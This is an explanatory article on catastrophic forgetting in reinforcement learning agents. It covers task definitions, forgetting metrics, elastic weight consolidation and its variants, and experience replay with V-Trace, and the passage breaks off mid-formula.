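# Catastrophic forgetting in reinforcement learning agents when tasks and goals change

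## Background on rewards, tasks and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on an earlier task when it trains on a later one. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually changes them until the outputs fit the current data. A network usually uses the same weights for all the tasks it has learned, so changing them to suit a new task can worsen its performance on an old one, even when some other setting of the weights would have suited both.

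In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Developers normally train the agent for one purpose and then freeze its weights. If the purpose changes, they can train the agent further, at the risk that it forgets what it already does well, or they can retrain from scratch on old and new data together. Retraining from scratch is the most common practice, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). For a large language model, doing so may cost millions of dollars each time.

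### Agents, rewards and tasks

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy $\pi(a|s)$, a probability for each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

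$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value function $v_\pi(s)$ gives the average return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$.

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five cells, with a charging dock in cell 1 at the left end and a shelf in cell 5 at the right. It starts in a cell between them and can step left or right. Reaching the shelf earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot always steps right, it gets from cell 2 to the shelf in three steps, so the value of cell 2 is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. The values of cells 3 and 4 are 0.9 and 1.

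When the owner moves the reward to the dock, the cells, the possible steps and their results stay the same, and the robot's camera shows the same corridor. But the value of always stepping right drops to 0 everywhere, and the best action in every middle cell reverses. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as one stationary MDP, meaning one whose parts do not change over time. By that definition, reaching the shelf and reaching the dock are two tasks, although only the reward differs.

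The reward function is normally the agent's only information about the goal. Some agents also receive a task label or written instruction, but the corridor robot does not, so it can learn of the new goal only through the rewards it collects. If it keeps walking right, it receives only zeros, from which it can learn that the shelf no longer gives a reward. To discover that the dock does, it has to try the other direction.

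In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) assume that a reward function captures all of an agent's relevant goals, which is known as the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns what some reward function could express, so the function an engineer actually wrote may still fail to express what the engineer meant. Khetarpal and colleagues list the origin of tasks and rewards as an open problem in the field, and note that decades of complaints about hand-written rewards have done little to reduce agents' dependence on them.

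### Where the training data come from

In on-policy learning, the agent learns from data its current policy has just generated. The corridor robot takes some steps, updates its weights on them and discards the record. In off-policy learning, it can also use steps chosen by an older version of its policy or by a human operator. Off-policy agents often keep a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each record in the buffer holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

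A replay buffer could reduce forgetting because it keeps old experience in the training data. However, each record stores the reward that the step earned at the time, which can be out of date once the goal changes. A record from the robot's shelf period lists a reward of 1 for stepping into cell 5, so training on it after the change pushes the robot back toward a goal that its owner has dropped. Labeling each record with its task would remove the problem, if somebody knows which task each record belongs to.

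Another family of remedies limits how far the policy may move. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when their action distributions are equal, and otherwise its value generally depends on their order. Suppose the old policy steps left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new one steps left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Then KL(new‖old) is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$, while KL(old‖new) is $0.5 \ln 0.556 + 0.5 \ln 5 \approx 0.51$. If the new policy never steps right, KL(new‖old) rises only to 0.69, but KL(old‖new) becomes infinite. A penalty on KL(old‖new) therefore prevents the agent from completely abandoning any action the old policy sometimes took,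 while a penalty on KL(new‖old) discourages this but allows it. Each divergence covers only the states in which it is computed, so a small divergence in the states an agent visits now is weak evidence about the states it has stopped visiting.

### How new training erases old skills

The term goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who trained a small neural network to add in 1989. As French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network first learned the 17 sums that include a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the first set had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget some of the first,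 but gradually.

A predictor with only two weights can reproduce the effect. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training on an example adds or subtracts a multiple of its input from the weights, depending on the sign of the error, until the output equals the target. Task A has input (1, 0.5) and target 1, and Task B has input (0.5, 1) and target −1.

| Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
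|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), before training | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.4), after training on A | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0.08, −1.04), after further training on B alone | −0.44 | −1 |
| (2, −2), a solution to both | 1 | −1 |

After task A, the output on B is 0.8, which is 1.8 too high. Training on B corrects this by subtracting 1.44 times B's input from the weights, and the output on A falls from 1 to −0.44. The weights (2, −2) would solve both tasks, but B alone is solved by every pair of weights for which $0.5w_1 + w_2 = -1$. Training on B stops at the pair nearest to the weights learned on A, because the error on B is already zero there, and so it never reaches (2, −2).

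If the trainer keeps alternating between A and B, each further switch cuts the remaining distance to (2, −2) by a fifth. After the second round on B, the output on A is 0.08, which is up from −0.44 but still poor, and it climbs toward 1 with each further round. Mixing the two tasks in small amounts reaches the same point without the swings, and replay relies on this.

The damage in the example comes from the overlap between the two inputs. If B's input had been (−0.5, 1), at right angles to A's, training on B would not have changed the output on A. French argued that forgetting in larger networks also results largely from overlap, in their case between the internal patterns of activity that different inputs produce. Networks in which only a few units respond to each input forget less, but they also tend to generalize less well to new examples. Overlap is useful when tasks agree. If B's target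 had been 0.8, training on A would also have solved B.

A learner that scores low on an old task may still retain traces of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, found that a network could often relearn old material very quickly. Later work found cases in which the earlier training did not speed up relearning. French also describes a parallel in rats, in which the timing of a reward changed. The rats learned to press a lever for food that came after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted to the return of the 40-second delay no faster than they had to the 8-second delay, as if they had retained nothing from the first training. Rats that had initially learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly.

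### Conflicts that no single policy can solve

Older work often uses "catastrophic interference" as another name for forgetting. It helps to reserve "interference" for a different problem, in which two tasks require different outputs for the same input. If A and B both had the input (1, 0.5), with targets 1 and −1, no pair of weights could give both answers. Minimizing the squared error on an even mix of the two data sets would give an output of 0, which is wrong for both tasks, and a larger replay buffer would not change that.

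A third input that is 0 for task A and 1 for task B supplies the missing information, and the weights (0.8, 0.4, −2) then solve both tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) includes a "task descriptor" in its framework for this reason. The descriptor can be as simple as a number that identifies the task, or it can be a paragraph of text. The corridor robot needs similar information because in cell 3 it should step right to reach the shelf and left to reach the dock, and it can't tell which is its goal just from seeing cell 3.

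Whether an agent should keep an old answer depends on why the answer changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "virtual drift", in which new kinds of input appear but the right answers to old inputs stay the same, from "real drift", in which the right answer to an old input changes. Forgetting is harmful under virtual drift, but under real drift the old answer is wrong, and Cossu and colleagues accept that some forgetting is then desirable. They add that old conditions can recur, so it is still useful to have a way to recover earlier knowledge. The move from shelf to dock is real drift. If the robot's owner will never want parcels again, the robot loses nothing by forgetting the shelf, but if the owner alternates between the two goals, it should remember both and work out which one currently applies, possibly without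 being told.

### An agent that chooses its own data

In supervised learning, a network trains on inputs paired with answers, and the experimenter decides what it sees. A reinforcement learning agent's own behavior determines much of what it sees. Dohare and colleagues point out that the agent's data can change even when its environment stays the same, because its policy changes. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue that a failure to explore therefore limits the evidence available for adapting later.

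An agent that stops visiting a situation also stops practicing it, so it can forget what to do there. Once the robot has learned to head for the dock, it rarely enters cell 4. If a neural network computes its policy, training on cells 2 and 3 still changes the outputs for cell 4, because all three cells use the same weights, and little new experience from cell 4 arrives to correct them. A skill that has decayed a little brings less reward, so the agent may use it less, and it can then decay further.

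Khetarpal and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the training optimizes. Over a whole lifetime the agent should maximize the full discounted sum

$$J_{\text{continuing}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k}\right]$$

but common methods for episodic tasks stop the sum at the end of the current episode. That is harmless as long as all episodes come from the same source. When the source changes, the shortened sum leaves out every future episode of another kind. Their example is a taxi-driving agent whose traffic and demand differ between the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening. If it optimizes for whatever hour it is in, it takes many learning steps for the morning rush with no regard for the evening, and then the reverse. An agent that knew what share of its future each period makes up could balance its updates accordingly. The difficulty is that the future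 is generally unknown, so the agent has to work from an expectation about which tasks will return.

### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

A continual learner can lose stability, the ability to keep old skills, or plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. To test for forgetting, researchers return the agent to an old task and measure its score. To test for loss of plasticity, they give it a new task, no harder than the earlier ones, and measure how well it learns.

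Dohare and colleagues ran the latter test on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained networks to distinguish one pair of categories after another. Early in the series, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings they did worse. The score covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs cannot explain the decline.

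They then trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and worse after each later change. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most units in its network had gone dormant. Two measures largely prevented the decline: a penalty on large weights, and an algorithm that keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values.

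*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of plasticity loss. A network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Meinert and colleagues also mention the "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply just after a task switch and later recovers. This drop can be mistaken for forgetting, and testing only at that moment will overstate the lasting damage.

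Forgetting and failure to learn are each easy to avoid alone. Freezing an agent's weights prevents all forgetting but also all learning. Storing a separate network for every task preserves everything the agent has learned, but requires more memory with each task. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third requirement to stability and plasticity: scalability, the ability to learn many tasks with limited memory and computation.

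### Measuring what an agent keeps

Most measures of forgetting start from a table of scores. After each stage of training, the experimenter tests the agent on every task, including those it has not yet trained on. The following success rates are made up.

| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Training on task 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Training on task 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
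| Training on task 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Write $R_{i,j}$ for the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. The average performance at the end is the mean of the last row, here 0.65. Backward transfer is the change in earlier tasks that later training has caused. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute it as

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

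Performance on task 1 fell from 0.70 to 0.30 and performance on task 2 rose from 0.70 to 0.80, so backward transfer is $(-0.40 + 0.10)/2 = -0.15$. Negative backward transfer means forgetting, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting.

Other definitions of forgetting give different values for the same table. Pan and colleagues count any improvement as zero, so the gain on task 2 cannot hide the loss on task 1, and the average is $(0.40 + 0)/2 = 0.20$. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) measures loss from the agent's best score on each task before the final stage. Task 1 had reached 0.90 after training on task 2, so its loss is 0.60 and the average is $(0.60 - 0.10)/2 = 0.25$. The paper also reports "negative backward transfer", which is BWT with the sign reversed (0.15 here), so lower is better. Results from different papers are comparable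 only if the definitions match.

Forward transfer is the help or harm that earlier training gives to a later task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the score on each task just before training on it begins and subtract the score of an untrained network. Task 2 stood at 0.30 against 0.10, and task 3 at 0.10 against 0.10, which gives an average of 0.10. A reinforcement learning agent, however, may start a new task with no success and still learn it faster because of what came before. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, therefore compares whole learning curves:

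$$\text{forward transfer to task } i = \frac{a_i - s_i}{1 - s_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the experienced agent's average success rate while it trains on task $i$, and $s_i$ is the average for an agent that learns the task from scratch. If the experienced agent averages 0.6 and the fresh one 0.5, forward transfer is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. This comparison requires a separate training run for every task, which roughly doubles the computation. *CORA* (2021), another set of benchmarks, avoids this by going back to the score before training and comparing it with that of a randomly acting agent.

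### Two definitions of continual reinforcement learning

Researchers in continual reinforcement learning study agents in this situation, and they have defined the field in two main ways. Khetarpal and colleagues start from change in the environment. In their general problem, the states, actions, rewards, transitions and the agent's observations may all depend on time. They classify problems by scope, meaning which of these parts change, and by driver, meaning whether the agent's own actions influence the change. If only the goal changes, the scope is the reward alone. They concede that unrestricted change would make learning impossible, so most researchers assume either that change comes in separate steps or that its speed is limited. They also prove that an MDP with changing rewards or transitions is equivalent to a fixed one in which the agent cannot see part of the state, so a changed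 goal can also be described as a goal that depends on something hidden.

Abel and colleagues look at the agent instead. They call a problem continual if no optimal agent ever stops learning. To make this exact, they pick a set of fixed behaviors, the "basis", such as all the policies that a given network can express, one for each setting of its weights. An agent learns by switching among members of the basis, and it stops learning when it settles on one forever. Their example has ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world switches, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. They compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. One kept updating its estimates at a constant rate, and the other slowed its updates to nothing. Over 250 runs, the constant-rate version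 earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

Abel and colleagues define an environment as something that can depend on everything that has happened so far, so their definition covers the changing worlds of Khetarpal and colleagues. Its weakness is that whether a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis. The corridor problem is continual if each policy in the basis looks only at the current cell. If the basis also includes the policy "go to the end that most recently gave a reward, and try the other one if it gives none", that single fixed rule handles every change of goal and nothing remains to learn. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that limits on memory and computation usually determine the basis in practice.

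Neither definition requires an agent to remember. The constant-rate learner in the grid worlds is a continual learner even though it overwrites its estimates after each switch and learns them again. Memory would help it, because the same ten worlds keep coming back. The usual test trains an agent on each task once and then grades it on all of them. Khetarpal and colleagues criticize this test when nothing suggests that old tasks will return. In that case, the agent's rewards have given it no evidence that the old tasks still matter, so it has had no reason to remember them.

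In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) reject the separation of training from testing, the MDP, and the search for one optimal policy. They would judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have received, from the situations it actually encountered, had it followed an alternative such as a single fixed policy. This measure requires no resets or assumptions about how the world changes. But it cannot rank two agents, because each encounters different situations, and Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that benchmarks may still have to use expected reward.

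## Protecting important weights while learning Atari games

By the mid-2010s, a neural network could learn to play an Atari video game at human level from the screen and the score. One network could also learn several games if its training data mixed them, but when the games came one after another, it forgot the earlier ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how much each weight matters to the tasks already learned and penalizes changes to the weights that matter most. The idea came partly from experiments on mice, in which some connections between brain cells grew when the animals learned a skill and stayed enlarged for months.

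The paper made forgetting an active research problem in deep reinforcement learning. Newer methods have overtaken EWC, but van de Ven (2025) notes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that a large proportion of continual learning studies still use it as a baseline.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

A large network usually has many weight settings that perform equally well, so some solution to task B probably lies close to the solution already found for task A. Finding it without A's data is difficult, and plain training failed to do so in the two-weight example.

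EWC treats the weights, written together as $\theta$, as unknown quantities about which the data give evidence. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the data for the two tasks, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta|D_A,D_B) = \log p(D_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior after task A, the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data, which serves as the prior for task B. This term contains everything the agent needs to keep from A. An agent that could use the exact posterior would not forget, but nobody can compute it for a large network, so EWC approximates it in three steps. Huszár (2017) explains them clearly in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*.

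Training on A ended at weights $\theta_A$, where $-\log p(\theta|D_A)$ has a local minimum. Its slope there is zero, so close to $\theta_A$ it has roughly the shape of a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta|D_A) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})(\theta_j-\theta_{A,j}) + \text{constant}$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. In steep directions, a small move away from $\theta_A$ makes performance on task A much worse.

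The next step replaces $H$ with the number of training examples times the Fisher information matrix $F$, which needs only first derivatives. This is reasonable if the network already predicts A's data almost perfectly. The diagonal entry for weight $i$ is

$$F_{i} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_A}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta_A}$$

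To estimate the Fisher information for weight $i$, the network is given an input $x$ from task A, and an output $y$ is sampled from the probabilities it predicts. The estimate is the squared derivative of the log-probability of $y$ with respect to weight $i$, averaged over many samples. A weight that doesn't affect the outputs has a value of zero. The full Fisher matrix also has an entry for each pair of weights, which is the average product of their derivatives.

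If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions, in either direction, is about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. A penalty based on $F$ therefore limits how much the network's behavior changes on task A's inputs, at least for small weight changes.

Finally, EWC drops all the entries for pairs and keeps the diagonal. A constant $\lambda$, which the experimenter tunes, takes the place of the number of examples. While learning task B, the network minimizes

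$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2$$

The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

### What the diagonal leaves out

In the two-weight example, task A had the input (1, 0.5), and training on it left the weights at (0.8, 0.4). If the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher entries are products of the inputs: 1 for the first weight, 0.25 for the second, and 0.5 for the pair. The table compares three ways of choosing among the weights that fit task B exactly.

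| Penalty on changes | Weights after B | Output on A (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for both weights | (0.08, −1.04) | −0.44 |
| Diagonal Fisher, (1, 0.25) | (0.59, −1.29) | −0.06 |
| Full Fisher matrix | (2, −2) | 1 |

The equal penalty gives the same result as plain training. The diagonal penalty shifts more of the change to the second weight, which matters less to task A, and so prevents some of the damage. Only the full-matrix penalty reaches the solution to both tasks.

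To get from (0.8, 0.4) to (2, −2), the first weight rises by 1.2 and the second falls by 2.4. On A's input, these changes cancel. The full matrix therefore gives zero penalty, since its penalty is proportional to $(\delta_1 + 0.5\,\delta_2)^2$, the squared change in A's output. The diagonal penalty is proportional to $\delta_1^2 + 0.25\,\delta_2^2$, which is 2.88 for the perfect solution and 0.76 for the one in the table's second row. The diagonal can identify weights that matter little on their own, but because it treats each weight separately, it also penalizes changes that are harmless together.

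Its advantage is that it is much smaller than a full matrix. The network in the Atari experiment had roughly 6.5 million weights, so a full matrix would have had more than 40 trillion entries.

The table also assumes that B takes absolute priority. With $\lambda = 1$ and half the squared error as B's loss, the diagonal penalty leaves A's output at 0.14 and B's at −0.66, so neither output reaches its target. A larger $\lambda$ would protect A more but leave B less well learned.

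Even so, the diagonal can be good enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained networks to read handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task after it switched to the second. With an equal penalty on all weights, it retained much more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task well and retained the first.

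### Ten games in one network

For the reinforcement learning test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action from the last four screen images and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. They drew ten games at random from 19 that a DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames when trained on each game alone. The agent played the games one at a time in random order, spending a long period on each and returning to each several times. After each period they tested it on all ten games without letting it learn from the tests.

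At each switch between games, they estimated the Fisher diagonal from 100 small batches of recent experience and added a penalty for changing weights important to the game just played. A game received this protection only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it.

The agent had to infer which game it was playing. For each game, it kept a simple statistical model that gave the probability of each pixel's value in a shrunken image of the screen. It identified the current game as the one whose model best explained the recent images. The comparison always included a blank model, and when that model explained the images best, the agent registered a new game.

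The inferred game determined which penalties applied and which replay buffer the agent trained from, since each game had its own. It also selected a small set of game-specific parameters. Unit $i$ in a layer computed

$$y_i = g_i^{c}\left(\sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i^{c}\right)$$

where all games shared the weights $W$, and each game $c$ had its own offset $b_i^c$ and multiplier $g_i^c$. These play the same role as the third input in the earlier example of interference, because they let the network respond differently to similar images in different games.

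Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total for ten games was 10. They averaged the results over ten sets of games, with four runs per set. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never played more than one game well at a time, whereas with EWC it learned to play several. The totals diverged only when games that EWC had protected began to be repeated. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the total only modestly, so its own system for recognizing games worked well.

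The EWC agent still scored less than ten separate DQNs would have. Capping scores at human level also hides some forgetting, since an agent that falls from three times the human score to human level loses nothing in the total. The penalty was one of several protections, alongside separate buffers and game-specific parameters, so the experiment is better evidence for the whole system than for the penalty alone.

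### Task boundaries and accumulating penalties

EWC records the weights and estimates their importance when a task ends, so it needs a way to identify that point. The original version also needs a way to identify the current task. The Atari agent could do this because the games look different, but the corridor robot could not identify its goal this way because it receives the same images under either goal.

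Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, removed part of this requirement. Their version treats all earlier tasks alike, so it needs only the time of each switch. They suggest that a change in reward statistics could reveal when a switch happens, which could in principle work for the corridor robot too. Their experiments assumed that the times of task changes were known, and they left gradual change for later work.

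Another objection concerns sequences of three or more tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights the network had when that task ended. Huszár showed that this counts early tasks twice. Suppose a network has one weight, task A is best solved at 0 and task B at 1, and both are equally sensitive to errors. After A, the weight is 0. Training on B with a penalty that pulls toward 0 leaves it at 0.5, a fair compromise. For a third task, EWC keeps the penalty anchored at 0 and adds another anchored at 0.5. Together they pull toward 0.25, which favors A. Huszár instead uses a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with the combined strength of both. This also keeps memory constant, because the agent no longer stores old weights for every task. Huszár adds that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task can partly hide the bias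 in experiments.

Schwarz and colleagues adopted the single spring in a variant called online EWC and let its stiffness fade. After task $i$, the total importance becomes

$$F^*_i = \gamma F^*_{i-1} + F_i$$

with $\gamma$ below 1. In a test on 50 handwritten alphabets they set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so by the time the network reached the last alphabet, the first one's importance counted for only about 8% of its original value. They call this "graceful forgetting", and argue that a network of fixed size has to give up something old to make room for the new. After one pass through the alphabets, online EWC averaged 70% accuracy, the original EWC 67% and plain training 26%. Separate networks reached 88%. In another test, with a small network and very short training on each task, the original EWC did better than the online version because it held on more firmly to the early tasks.

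### Lost plasticity and Progress & Compress

In the original version of EWC, weights can only become more constrained over time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the effect of this in a simple linear network that memorized random patterns. EWC preserved more memories than plain training until the network was full, and fewer after that. They warn that a full network may become unable to retrieve old memories or store new ones. They did not see this problem in the digit or Atari experiments, probably because those networks were far from full.

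Schwarz and colleagues nevertheless found a large loss of plasticity in a sequence of only six Atari games. They trained agents on a new game after one to five others and measured their performance as a percentage of that of an agent trained only on the new game.

| Method | After 1 earlier game | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Online EWC | 53% | 49% | 57% |
| Plain training | 117% | 117% | 98% |
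| Progress & Compress, new-task network | 127% | 125% | 128% |

They attribute EWC's low scores to the accumulation of penalties. But the score was already 55% after a single earlier game and hardly changed after that, which suggests that one strong penalty was enough to cause the problem. Similarity between the tasks also matters. On a series of 3D mazes, earlier training helped all the methods on a new maze, though it helped online EWC least. Later researchers saw the loss of plasticity again when they applied EWC to large robot policies.

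Progress & Compress separates learning from remembering. One network, the "active column", learns the new task with no penalty at all and can draw on features from a second network, the "knowledge base", whose weights stay frozen. When the task ends, the roles reverse. The active column stays fixed while the knowledge base learns to imitate it, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{active}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})\right] + \text{online EWC penalty}$$

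The average runs over states that the active column visits. This direction of the divergence keeps the knowledge base from dropping any of the active column's actions. The method stores no old data and has a fixed size.

The scores above 120% belong to the active column, which does not have to remember the earlier games. The knowledge base must remember them, so EWC still limits what it can learn. Over five rounds of the six games, the knowledge base clearly beat the alternatives on several games and roughly matched them or did slightly worse on the others. On the alphabets, it reached 83% after five rounds, compared with 79% for online EWC alone.

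### Are the importance estimates right?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates of each weight's importance by adding random noise to the weights of agents trained on a single game, such as Breakout. Noise spread evenly over all weights hurt the score more than noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values, so the Fisher diagonal carries information about importance. They then added noise only where the Fisher estimate was zero, which should have done no harm, but it hurt the agent as much as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. EWC thus overstated the certainty that some weights did not matter, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered probably its main limitation.

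One possible reason is that the Fisher matrix describes the effect of very small changes to the weights, while training on a new game can change them a lot. The estimate also depends on the sampled experience, so a weight that matters only in rare situations can look unimportant.

How researchers calculate the Fisher diagonal also matters, and the original paper did not explain how it was done. Van de Ven compared five methods on a sequence of image tasks. The exact calculation, which averages over every answer the network could give, gave 84.9% accuracy. A common shortcut, which uses only the correct answer for each image, gave 83.3%, while training without EWC gave 69.5%. A cruder shortcut, which squares the combined gradient of a batch of images, scored about the same as the first shortcut, but its best value of $\lambda$ was very different. Copying $\lambda$ from another paper can therefore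 make EWC look worse than it is.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found a more basic problem with the shortcut that uses correct answers. In the last layer, it makes a weight's importance proportional to $(p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. The better the network has learned an answer, the less EWC protects it. The exact calculation reduces the problem because its factor is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, but this factor also shrinks toward zero as $p$ approaches 1.

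Schwarz and colleagues had reported the opposite bias, with larger Fisher values for more deterministic policies. Both findings can be true. A more deterministic policy makes the factor above smaller, but the Fisher value also depends on how strongly each weight affects the network's raw scores, and that effect may be larger in such a network. Schwarz and colleagues rescaled each task's Fisher matrix to the same overall size, which prevents one task from dominating the others but does not correct errors within a task.

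Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of the network's raw scores when calculating importance. A confident correct answer is then treated as a confident mistake, which produces a large gradient and therefore strong protection. The reversed quantity no longer approximates the curvature in the Bayesian derivation, so the fix is justified mainly by its results. In one test, a network learned 50 image categories and then 50 more in ten groups of five, without storing old images. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with the fix. When the network learned 100 categories in 20 equal groups, the fix raised final accuracy from 5.5% to 18.0%.

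Part of the gap may come from a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, a code library that, according to van de Ven, uses the crude batch shortcut. They describe the corrected method as a competitive baseline and do not aim for the state of the art. They also tested it only on classifying images and answering questions about them, so it is still unclear whether the method helps reinforcement learning agents.

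## Mixing replayed and new experience in DeepMind Lab

Elastic weight consolidation preserves knowledge of old tasks in the network's weights and discards the experience. The alternative is to keep the experience and continue training on it. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) did this in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* with a method called CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay). Until then, researchers had used replay buffers mainly to speed up learning on a single task. To avoid forgetting, they had often used large amounts of computing power to train on all tasks at once.

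CLEAR normally takes half of its training data from the agent's latest experience, for plasticity, and half from a replay buffer, for stability. The agent receives no task labels and no signal when the task changes. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play in parallel. Each actor records a short stretch of play, adds it to the buffer, draws an older stretch at random and sends both to a central learner, which updates the weights. Most of the experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D worlds that the agent sees in first person.

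### Why old records mislead a changed policy

Each record in the buffer reflects how an earlier version of the agent acted. Suppose a state offers two actions, left with a reward of 1 and right with a reward of 0, and the episode ends after either one. An old policy chose each half the time, so its records average 0.5. The current policy chooses left with probability 0.9, so the state's true value is now 0.9, and averaging the old records would underestimate it. Longer episodes make the problem worse because the return also depends on every later action. A good action can look bad in the records if the old policy usually made a serious mistake a few steps later.

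Importance sampling corrects the average by weighting each record by $\pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$, the probability of the action under the current policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the old policy $\mu$. The weights here are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for right. The weighted average is $0.5 \times 1.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0 = 0.9$, the correct value.

Over several steps, however, the ratios multiply. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.8 give a weight of 357, so a handful of records can swamp all the others. V-Trace, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced, limits the ratios. Its target for the value of the state at time $t$, looking $n$ steps ahead, is

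$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{k-t}\left(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1} c_i\right)\rho_k\left(r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\right)$$

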